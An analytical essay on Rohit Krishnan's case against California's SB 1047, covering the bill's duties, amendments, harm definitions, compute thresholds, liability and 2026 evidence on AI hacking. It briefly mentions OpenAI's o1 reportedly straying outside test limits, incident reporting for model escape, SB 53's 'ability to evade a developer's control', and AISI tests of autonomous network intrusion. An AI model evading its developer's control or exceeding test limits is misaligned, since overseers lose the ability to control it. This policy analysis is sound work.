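# Rohit Krishnan's case against California's SB 1047

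## The bill and Krishnan's writing on it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, carried it through both houses of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, opposed the bill. He argued that nobody had evidence for the gravest harms the bill was meant to prevent, and that lawmakers should write light rules for the uses of AI instead of regulating models by their size.

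A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train it by feeding it text and repeatedly adjusting those numbers until it predicts the text well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models with more training compute have tended to be more capable, so legislators can use compute as a rough way to identify the most powerful systems without testing each one. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. The final version of SB 1047 targeted them by defining a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a cost of more than $100 million.

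Most frontier developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, creating open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta did this in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* described it as by far the most powerful open-weight model up to that point, and noted that startups and academic researchers depend on such models. Open-weight models are awkward for a safety law because developers cannot take back weights they have published.

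### What a developer would have had to do

The bill's central requirement was a written safety plan, called a safety and security protocol, which a developer had to have in place before it began to train a covered model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, went through the August text clause by clause in *Guide to SB 1047*. By his reading, the plan had to set out protections that would, if they worked, satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible developer would take in the circumstances. It had to state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. It also had to include a testing procedure and explain how the developer would handle the risk that someone modifies the model after training. These details mattered because the bare definition of a protocol would have allowed an empty plan. Mowshowitz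 joked that Meta could have met that definition with a plan to laugh at safety, as long as the plan also bound Meta to laugh.

The developer then had to follow the plan, review it every year and publish a redacted copy along with the results of its safety tests. The state Attorney General could ask for the full version. The developer had to keep it for as long as the model was available, plus five years, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects the official digests of successive versions of the bill.

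Testing mattered because of the bill's one flat prohibition. A developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Earlier versions of the bill instead used the concept of a model's "hazardous capability".

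The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, and this provision caused the most confusion. It covered the training run, the model and any modified versions, but only copies that the developer controlled. Critics said that open-weight developers could never comply because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the definition did not require this. He regarded this as a gap in the bill, because nobody could shut down an open-weight model if that became necessary. Developers also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which suggests that the drafters expected hospitals or utilities to come to rely on these systems.

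The bill required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on the model, unauthorised use of it to cause a critical harm, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Each counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Developers also had to have cybersecurity measures strong enough to protect against "sophisticated actors", notify the Attorney General within 30 days of deploying a new model, submit a yearly statement of compliance and, from 2026, undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm.

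The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check which customers meant to train a covered model. It protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It directed the state to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups, but only if a later budget funded it.

Krishnan said the finished bill "still would've created a lot of restrictions". Mowshowitz called it the best "light-touch" bill anyone was going to get. He thought it mainly added transparency to existing law, because a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe could already expect ruinous lawsuits. Both descriptions fit the text. The bill lists many duties, but most require a developer to write something down, publish it or report it. The security measures, the shutdown capability and the bar on risky releases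 go further, and could have changed what a company built or when it shipped.

### From the February text to the veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" and stressed that startups building less potent models would have no obligations under it. That spring, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis listed the co-sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and a coalition of industry associations already opposed the bill.

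The bill's first version relied on a "positive safety determination." The law firm Foley explained in *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a developer made this determination when it reasonably believed that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, even after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. By late April, a "limited duty exemption" had replaced the determination. A developer could claim the exemption for a model no more capable than others already known to be safe, but had to certify the claim under penalty of perjury.

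Hardly anyone outside Sacramento was paying attention to the bill at that point. Mowshowitz recounts in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that a burst of strong objections appeared on Twitter and Substack at the end of April. The Senate still passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1.

The June amendments narrowed the bill by adding the $100 million floor. Until then, the bill had covered any model that was trained with compute above the threshold or that performed as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. In its analysis of 18 June, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee relied on the new floor when it called the requirements "not onerous", but it acknowledged that the enforcement provisions, the whistleblower rules and the new Board of Frontier Models all needed more work. The committee also discussed oversight in the face of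 a loss of control that might end in human extinction, so the bill's supporters in the legislature were still defending it in those terms as late as June.

The bill had changed again by July. According to the CalMatters digest of that version, it would require annual outside audits starting in 2028 and create a Frontier Model Division, a new state office under the board that would receive developers' certifications. Developers would still make those certifications under penalty of perjury. The limited duty exemption was not in the final text. Mowshowitz later wrote that opponents had forced it out, and he thought the bill was worse without it.

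The August amendments, made in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, changed the bill the most. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for many of them as its condition for supporting the bill. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a less strict duty of reasonable care, and they limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. They also removed the planned Frontier Model Division and replaced the perjury clause with an ordinary statement of compliance to the Attorney General. The release ban changed by a few words. In the July digest it covers a risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and in the August digest a risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one.

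Not all of the August changes favoured industry. The committee brought the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and required developers to publish their safety plans, with redactions. It also enlarged the board, which in the final text had nine members and issued the rules for auditors.

The Assembly passed this version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. *In Support of SB 1047*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson's appeal to the governor, gives the Senate vote as 32 to 1, but that was the May vote on the earlier text. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though the bill had become milder, probably because of the public fight in between. By July, according to Fortune (2024), the bill's supporters included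 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and its opponents included the venture capital firm a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator, whose chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed the campaign for the bill as "EA just doing EA things". EA is effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risk from AI.

Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, arguing mainly that it sorted models by size and ignored where people would deploy them.

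Because SB 1047 went through so many versions, any objection to it has to be judged against the text at the time. The warning that developers risked prosecution for perjury was accurate in April, however remote the danger, but out of date by September, because the Assembly had deleted the clause. The same applies to complaints about the Frontier Model Division and to the fear that cheaper computing would soon pull small companies over the compute threshold.

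### What Krishnan published

Krishnan is a former investor with a background in engineering and economics. The economics background shows in his writing on the bill. He proposes, for example, that government should first find out how good AI is and what harm it does, and he asks where the equivalent of the Congressional Budget Office or the Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics is for AI.

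Krishnan's main text on SB 1047 is the essay "AI bill vetoed, what's next", which he published on Strange Loop Canon on 29 September 2024, within hours of the veto. In it he declines to argue again over whether the bill was a good one, "which plenty of others have done, including me". The only one of those earlier arguments that can be traced is a Twitter post from the end of April 2024, during the first wave of protest, when he and several others objected that the bill would be bad for California's economy. The legislature rewrote the bill at least twice after that post. Other people, including the policy writer Dean Ball and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, made that spring's detailed attacks on the bill's liability rules and its treatment of open-weight models.

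In late 2025 Krishnan argued on Strange Loop Canon with the blogger Scott Alexander about how much safety rules slow AI companies down. Alexander put it at one or two percent, and Krishnan thought that figure missed how compliance work slows everything else in an organisation. They were discussing safety regulation in general, more than a year after SB 1047 had died, so the exchange is evidence of how Krishnan thinks about the burden of regulation, not a further objection to the bill.

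Krishnan's case against SB 1047 therefore depends on the veto-day essay. He opens by telling readers outside California that the bill matters to them because it would have applied to nearly every large model, since nearly all of them have users in the state. He quotes the governor's veto message at length, sorts the dangers the bill might have addressed into three kinds, and asks what a legislature would have to know before regulating any of them in advance. The rest of the essay discusses what better rules would look like.

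Krishnan never examines the safety plan, the shutdown capability, the audits or the 72-hour reports. He grants that the bill "became more moderate as it went on", but still objects because he thinks its supporters had never settled what it was for. That objection is hard to answer by amendment, since it concerns the purpose of the whole bill and not the particular clauses that drew the August concessions on perjury and penalties. He comes closest to discussing a specific provision when he urges against adding "overseers and agencies" until lawmakers know what to do with them. The legislature had partly met that concern by dropping the Frontier Model Division, though it kept a larger board.

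## Defining the harm a law should prevent

The bill's list of disasters is the closest its operative text comes to a statement of purpose. The list changed little between February and August, though the duties around it changed a great deal. It was part of the definition of a "hazardous capability" in early versions and defines "critical harm" in the final one.

### From hazardous capability to critical harm

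Under the early definition, a covered model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. This applied even if the capability appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the comparison with having no covered model and covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model.

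| Element | Hazardous capability (early text) | Critical harm (final text) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same |
| Cyberattack | At least $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from such attacks, if the model conducts them or gives precise instructions |
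| Autonomous crime | At least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would break the Penal Code if a human did it | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage by a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human doing the same would commit a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Catch-all | Other threats of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity |
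| Comparison with life without the model | Significantly harder to cause without a covered model | No general comparison, but an exclusion for information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere |

The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. The $500 million threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026. The bill did not define "mass casualties" or "materially enabled", so courts would have had to define both.

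An early objection concerned the dollar figure. In the spring of 2024, the AI researcher Quintin Pope pointed out that the FBI had put cybercrime losses for 2023 at about $12.5 billion. If 5% of criminals used the best open-weight model available, that model would have a part in some $625 million of damage a year, even if it made none of the attacks worse. But the $500 million in the cyberattack clause counted only damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, so ordinary phishing emails would not count, however many there were. The catch-all was less clear, because nobody could know in advance what a court would consider comparable. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, rejected the whole designation as "unreasonable" in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, mainly because of how it might affect developers' liability.

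### Applying the definition to a computer worm

Suppose a moderately skilled IT contractor uses a covered coding model to write a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The contractor never mentions an attack, but asks for a network scanner, then code that triggers a flaw described in a public security bulletin, then a routine that installs software on many machines at once, and finally help with bugs. The worm gets into hospital networks and does $700 million of damage.

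Hospitals are clearly critical infrastructure, and the damage is above the threshold. If the worm had done the same amount of damage to clothing retailers, the cyberattack clause would probably not apply and the state would have to rely on the catch-all. It is less clear whether the model gave "precise instructions". The contractor used it both to write working attack code and to fix a bug in an ordinary installer. The attack code surely qualifies, but the bug fix probably doesn't.

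The exclusion for public information is even harder to apply. The bulletin was public, and textbooks explain how programs copy themselves, but an ordinary person with both would not have a working worm. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether finished code is "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible" when only the information used to write it is.

The early wording avoided that puzzle but ran into another, because the answer depended on who was using the model. An expert might have saved three weeks with it, whereas the contractor could not have written the worm at all without it. The definition did not specify which of them was the standard. It also compared the model with having no covered model, so a developer could not escape the definition by showing that a rival's covered model would have worked equally well. A smaller model below the compute threshold that could write the same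 worm would have helped the developer's case.

If the contractor had told an AI agent to break into the hospital's network and gone to bed, the clause on autonomous crime would also be relevant. Lawyers would have to decide how much supervision counts as "limited", and what it means for software to do something that would be a crime only if a human did it recklessly or on purpose.

Developers had to judge all of this before an attack, when it is harder to judge. Testers can find out whether a model writes working exploits for known flaws, but not which hospitals will have patched those flaws by the time someone tries to use them. The final bill partly allowed for this by requiring a testing procedure that took "reasonable care to evaluate" the risk, rather than proof of safety.

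### The three aims

In his Strange Loop Canon essay Krishnan begins with the general point that a regulation ought to come with a view of what it is good for, and says SB 1047 had diluted versions of several objectives. He lists three:

- **Extinction:** a model becomes capable enough to improve itself into a superintelligence and kills everyone by some unknown means.
- **Autonomous agents:** an AI system causes devastation on a large scale, for example through a hack or a bioweapon.
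- **Misuse:** a person uses a model to do something horrible, such as attacking the power grid.

Krishnan says the bill was first about extinction and shifted towards misuse as people asked questions. That describes the public argument better than the bill's text. Supporters in the legislature talked about extinction, but the bill's list of harms never mentioned it. The $500 million figure, which Krishnan describes as a later addition, was already in the bill in February. The clauses on weapons and cyberattacks mostly describe misuse, which is what he wants the law to target. He and the drafters therefore agreed that the law should prevent misuse, but disagreed about whether to regulate the model or the person using it.

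He objects that "there is no evidence" for the other two aims "at all", but he grants that there are "small indications which could go either way", such as reports that OpenAI's o1 model had strayed outside the limits of a test. Still, he says the models are "very far today from being able to do this". He concludes that law should focus on misuse, as most regulation of technology does.

Krishnan does not expect the models to stay harmless. People want useful AI, he argues, and a model that can rewrite a 240,000-line C++ codebase in Python can also do a lot of damage. This is a good argument against a law that tries to single out dangerous abilities, because the same skill can have harmless and harmful uses, as the contractor's requests for a scanner and an installer show. But it also weakens his case for waiting. If models become more dangerous as they become more useful, and companies are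 spending heavily to make them more useful, a legislator has some reason to expect more dangerous models even without a theory of superintelligence.

### When to regulate in advance

Krishnan says that to justify preemptive regulation, meaning rules made before anyone has demonstrated the harm, "we have to believe two things". The first is that we know roughly what will happen as models get bigger. His example of the rigour this requires is climate research, which he notes people still dispute heavily. The second is that developers are explicitly hiding capabilities or flaws that could do enormous damage, as critics say tobacco, lead and oil companies did. Even in those cases, he adds, the critics had science on at least one side.

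Taken literally, Krishnan's wording requires both a good forecast of harm and concealment by developers. That would be a very odd rule. If researchers could show with the confidence of climate science that the next generation of models would help people make pandemics, and every developer openly agreed, the government would still have to hold off. Krishnan probably doesn't believe this, since elsewhere in the essay he says that anyone using AI to develop a nuclear reactor had "better show the output is safe", without first asking whether the engineers are lying. The more charitable reading is that either condition is enough, with good forecasts justifying limits on what companies build and concealment justifying disclosure rules.

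Even on that reading, the conditions are hard to meet. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is hiding a dangerous flaw unless the law opens its records to inspection or protects employees who speak up. SB 1047 would have protected those employees and let the Attorney General see the full safety plan and audit report. Lawmakers shouldn't have to prove concealment before passing a disclosure law, because they would usually need such a law to find the proof.

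The demand for good forecasts is more defensible, but it leaves out the size of the harm. If a rule costs developers $20 million a year and the disaster it addresses would cost $500 million, the rule pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of that disaster by four percentage points. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, a cut of 0.04 points is enough. These numbers are invented, but in general, the worse the possible outcome, the less certain a legislator needs to be. Krishnan could fairly reply that nobody knows the real probabilities, and that a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any rule. He also counts the medicines and discoveries that a slower industry would fail to produce as part of the cost, which would raise the $20 million considerably.

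Supporters of regulation answer that waiting is also risky. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), about a narrower successor to SB 1047, quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible" if AI abilities jumped suddenly. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he refused to settle for rules that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

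Some supporters of SB 1047 also argued that the bill was light enough to pass now and improve later. Krishnan flatly rejected that argument, and he is persuasive here because a light burden does not make up for a benefit nobody has specified.

A better reply is that people can use an imperfect definition so long as they can test against it. Mowshowitz, a leading supporter of the bill, wrote in the spring of 2024 that he could give reasonable assurance that every publicly available model, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, lacked hazardous capability, and that the companies that made them thought so too. He therefore agreed with Krishnan about the models of the day, and the standard was usable, at least for models that were clearly harmless. It would have been hard to apply to a model that passed some of the tests for dangerous skills and failed others.

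By July 2025, SB 53 had tightened the definition by replacing "mass casualties" with death or serious injury to more than 100 people, raising the damage figure to $1 billion, and requiring the harm to come from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct. It also listed four dangerous capabilities, including expert-level help with weapons and the ability to evade a developer's control. The ability to evade control is closer to Krishnan's fear-of-extinction category than anything SB 1047 had listed.

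### The evidence by the end of 2026

Krishnan wrote that models were "very far" from such harms, by which he meant extinction and autonomous agents. Most of the evidence published since then is about hacking, which is relevant to agents and misuse but hardly to extinction.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and treated its hacking ability as so dangerous that it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics suspected that the danger was exaggerated. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, the work of turning a known flaw into an attack.

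Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's programme had paid for a lot of extra searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

These results are mainly relevant to misuse, since they concern what a model can do for a person who directs it. They are also close to the worm example, in which the contractor already knew of the flaw from a public bulletin and needed the exploit. Mythos Preview improved most at developing exploits.

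Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) bear more directly on autonomous agents. AISI builds simulated computer networks and has models attack them without human help. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up from its predecessors. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

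AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and its staff had chosen the target, so the result is evidence of the models' ability, not of any tendency to attack unprompted. But Krishnan had said the ability was missing. For hacking by autonomous agents, "very far" was out of date by the end of 2026. The tests do not cover bioweapons, which he included in the same category.

In the summer of 2026, models built by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). These incidents also fall under the category of autonomous agents, though they involved far less than $500 million of damage.

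The clearest evidence from real attacks concerns misuse. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to the agency, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agents make attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploit no new kinds of weakness and offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. A week later the agency published a post with a more alarming title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

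The November report gives Krishnan's case some support, because the first harm to appear was the one he wanted lawmakers to target. It gives less support to defining a dangerous model by whether it makes something new possible. An attack that once took a skilled team a month and now takes a cheap program one night is not new, but it might never have happened without the program. The bill's early definition of hazardous capability could have covered such an attack, since it depended on difficulty rather than novelty. The final bill's exclusion for public information would have made it easier to argue that the model had added nothing.

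Judging by the same evidence, forecasters could only partly have met Krishnan's demand for rough forecasts. Anyone extending Epoch AI's trend line would have expected exploit skills like those of Mythos Preview about seven months later than they came, which is a tolerable error for a legislature. Real attacks were harder to anticipate. On 3 November, Martin wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws coming to light. Three weeks later, the NCSC described an increase that had begun in September.

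## Deciding which models are covered and who is liable

An AI model could help someone cause a critical harm and still fall outside SB 1047, because nearly all of the bill's duties applied only to developers of covered models.

### The compute and cost thresholds

The final bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. That cost included only computing power, not salaries or data, and was calculated at average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A company with cheap chips of its own therefore could not avoid coverage by showing that it had spent less.

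LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, pointed out that the Biden administration had already used the bill's compute threshold. In the spring of 2024, the threshold was also above the compute used for the models on the market. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* put it above the estimated compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini models, and the only open-weight model likely to come near it was a large version of Llama 3 that Meta was still preparing.

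The legislature added the $100 million condition in June, and falling prices would soon have made it the condition that determined which models were covered. A few months earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had roughly estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that rate, a model just over the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations would still cost too little to be covered. Coverage would start just above about 1.43 × 10^26 operations, where the cost passes $100 million.

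Clark put the cost of renting older chips at $110 million, and at that price any model above 10^26 operations would have been covered. The table shows how the thresholds move as computing gets cheaper, without the bill's yearly adjustment for inflation.

| Price of 10^26 operations | Compute above which a new model is covered | Compute at which a fine-tuned model becomes a new covered model |
|---|---|---|
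| $110 million | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $70 million | 1.43 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $35 million | 2.86 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $20 million | 5 × 10^26 | just above 5 × 10^25 |

State officials could not have reversed this drift. The Government Operations Agency had to start updating the compute thresholds every year by 2027, but only a new law could change the dollar amounts. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, cutting the compute threshold to a tenth would have changed nothing, because a covered model would still have had to cost more than $100 million. Raising it to 2 × 10^26 would have exempted some models. Mowshowitz concluded that the agency could in practice only shorten the list of covered models. Many people in the debate believed otherwise, and he mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter were confident that the $100 million figure could not come down.

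The last column of the table concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the accompanying duties. This fixed a fault in the 16 May draft. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, that draft let one developer keep altering another's model indefinitely without taking on any of the liability.

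Supporters understood the original developer to remain responsible for smaller fine-tunes, but the bill's wording is less clear. Its list of derivatives that a developer had to answer for includes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, this leaves out a fine-tune that costs $2,000. That looks like a drafting error. It might not have mattered much, since the Attorney General could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm, but cheap fine-tuning is a common way to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

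### Model size as a test of danger

Krishnan objected to the whole approach. In his veto-day essay he listed principles for AI law that he said "have nothing to do with model size" or with the number of chips used in training. He also complained about bills that "only apply to some companies". He did not explain why compute is a poor measure. The closest he came in the essay was to quote Newsom's warning, from the veto message, that smaller, specialised models may turn out to be just as dangerous.

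The case against using training compute to decide which models are covered is stronger than either of them made it. Training compute measures what goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models each year. The $100 million floor makes this worse, because as chips get cheaper, a model has to use more compute to reach it, even as better methods reduce the compute developers need. Computation after training doesn't count, although OpenAI's o1, which came out a few weeks before the veto, got better results by using more computation on each answer. And because the bill counted each model separately, a company could have trained three models for $90 million each without any being covered.

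The performance test in the bill's early drafts partly solved this problem, since it would have stayed relevant as methods improved. But the bill's duties began before training, when a developer can only guess how well a model will perform, and a startup with a promising new technique might have guessed wrong.

Compute is much easier to know in advance. Developers have to budget for it, cloud companies can see the large orders, and two engineers with the same records should arrive at nearly the same number. A compute threshold also spares small firms the cost of proving that their models are harmless. Testing whether a model can help with a bioweapon takes specialists and money, but a firm that had spent $5 million on training could have used an invoice to show that it was exempt.

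A compute threshold can wrongly cover a harmless large model or miss a dangerous small one. The first mistake burdens a rich company with some paperwork and testing. The second is worse, but supporters argued that dangerous abilities would probably appear first in the most expensive models, giving lawmakers some time before cheaper ones caught up. That is plausible for general-purpose models but less convincing for a small model built for one field, such as biology, which seems to be the sort Newsom had in mind.

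SB 1047 used compute to decide which developers had to test their models for critical harm, which the bill defined separately. Krishnan is right that a model's size doesn't show whether it is dangerous, but the bill didn't use size to judge that. To show that using compute this way was a mistake, he would have needed to offer a better way to decide which developers had to test.

The obvious option is to regulate AI by how it is used. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) comes close to Krishnan's position. It argues that rules should follow the use of a system and the whole chain of risk around it, and should rely on technical proxies sparingly. Regulating by use works well for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, because the hospital is easy to find and already follows rules. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which has no particular use when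 its developer trains it, or for a criminal who doesn't intend to comply.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball, one of the bill's best-known critics, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar who works on liability for AI, offered a third option. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, whatever models they build and whatever people use them for. The paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), examines SB 1047 as one of its cases and leaves open how strict developers' duties should be.

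Some risks come from how a company behaves and have little to do with any single model. The paper's examples include how a developer handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. A law about models is an awkward way to regulate such behavior. A law that covered developers based on their total spending could also include the company with three $90 million models. SB 1047 already regulated developers to a small extent, since its whistleblower clause protected employees of a covered developer who warned about any dangerous model, including one below the thresholds. SB 53, the 2025 successor, kept a compute threshold but put its main safety duty on large developers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

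A developer-based law would not satisfy Krishnan, because it would still apply only to some companies and would select them by size, regardless of how anyone uses the AI. It would also miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model. Its advantage over SB 1047 is that large developers would remain covered even as each model became cheaper to train.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

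In August 2024 the bill's standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care, which California law already requires of nearly everyone. In its analysis that spring, the state Senate Judiciary Committee had cited the Civil Code section that makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care.

Suppose a developer runs the best tests available, finds nothing wrong and releases its model, and six months later someone discovers a way to make it design a dangerous virus. Under reasonable assurance, lawyers would argue about whether those tests justified confidence in the model. Under reasonable care, they would argue about whether the developer had behaved as a sensible company would, and the developer would have a good defence even though the model turned out to be dangerous. Neither standard required proof of safety. Mowshowitz adds that reasonable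 care lets a court weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit, whereas under strict liability a developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been.

The bill listed four things for a court to consider, none of them decisive:

- how good the developer's safety plan was
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the plans of other developers with similarly powerful models
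- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

The comparison with other developers could have raised or lowered the standard a developer had to meet. Once one company adopted a strong precaution, rivals without it would look careless, but if the whole industry was lax, a lax plan would look normal.

### Who could sue, and for how much

Only the Attorney General could have enforced the safety duties in court. Wiener said in May 2024 that he had personally rejected a right for any member of the public to sue, automatic liability for damage, and a licensing system. Employees could have asked a court to stop retaliation against them, and people injured by a model could still have sued under existing law.

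Developers could be fined up to 10% of the market price of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The August change limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. A developer that broke one of its duties could be penalized even if the result was only a single injury or some damaged property. Mowshowitz's summary of the bill incorrectly suggests that only a critical harm counted.

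Even so, $10 million is only 2% of the $500 million in damage that the bill used to mark a catastrophe. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which were the larger threat to a careless developer. Before any harm or imminent threat, the main remedy was a court order telling the developer to comply, which Mowshowitz thought was a big concession in a law about catastrophes. But the bill cancelled any contract term that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers, and it let courts look past corporate structures set up to escape paying.

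### How far Krishnan's own words go

Krishnan says little about liability in his veto-day essay. In his nuclear reactor example, he puts the burden of showing safety on whoever uses AI to design the reactor, but he doesn't discuss whether the model's developer should be liable when the user is a criminal.

Krishnan's fullest statement on who should be liable is *A few questions for policymaking in the age of AI*, from the spring of 2023, some ten months before Wiener introduced the bill. He compares the views of two economists in it. Robin Hanson wanted liability laws to make AI companies develop the technology safely, while Tyler Cowen thought it would be hard to attribute harmful outcomes directly to the companies. Krishnan leans towards Cowen. He writes that if a provider can't control how people use its technology, "a general liability is hard to put at their feet". He adds that if he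 made a billion dollars using language models, nobody would expect him to give part of it to OpenAI.

The argument about the billion dollars is weak. A customer who profits from a model has already paid for it, but if someone uses the model to attack a hospital, the patients there never agreed to anything. A ladder manufacturer gets no share of a house painter's profits but still has to pay if a badly made rung breaks.

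The point about control is better, but it is an argument against holding developers liable for everything people do with their models, which SB 1047 did not propose. According to Krishnan, Cowen would hold a developer liable for harm it could easily have prevented, which is close to a standard of reasonable care. Krishnan does not say whether he agrees. He later asks whether the blame should fall on the user, the manufacturer or someone in between, and suggests that the answer may differ between uses such as criminal sentencing and self-driving cars. These remarks don't commit him to opposing the liability standard in the final bill.

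### General-purpose tools and open-weight models

Other opponents went further. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), published on Cowen's blog, Ball argued that it is very hard to guarantee that nobody will use a general-purpose tool for "nefarious purposes". That April, Jeremy Howard compared AI models to web browsers, calculators and word processors, whose makers also cannot prevent every harmful use. He warned that if the law held the makers liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball asked readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. He was sure the computing industry would be worse for it, but he allowed that AI might be different enough to make the tradeoff worthwhile.

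They were right that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee every use, and that a safeguard against criminals often hinders everyone else. But Ball's comparison does not fit the final bill, because it would not have held a developer liable if the developer had taken reasonable care. Howard's warning about big businesses was also much weaker after June, when the $100 million floor limited the bill to companies that could afford lawyers.

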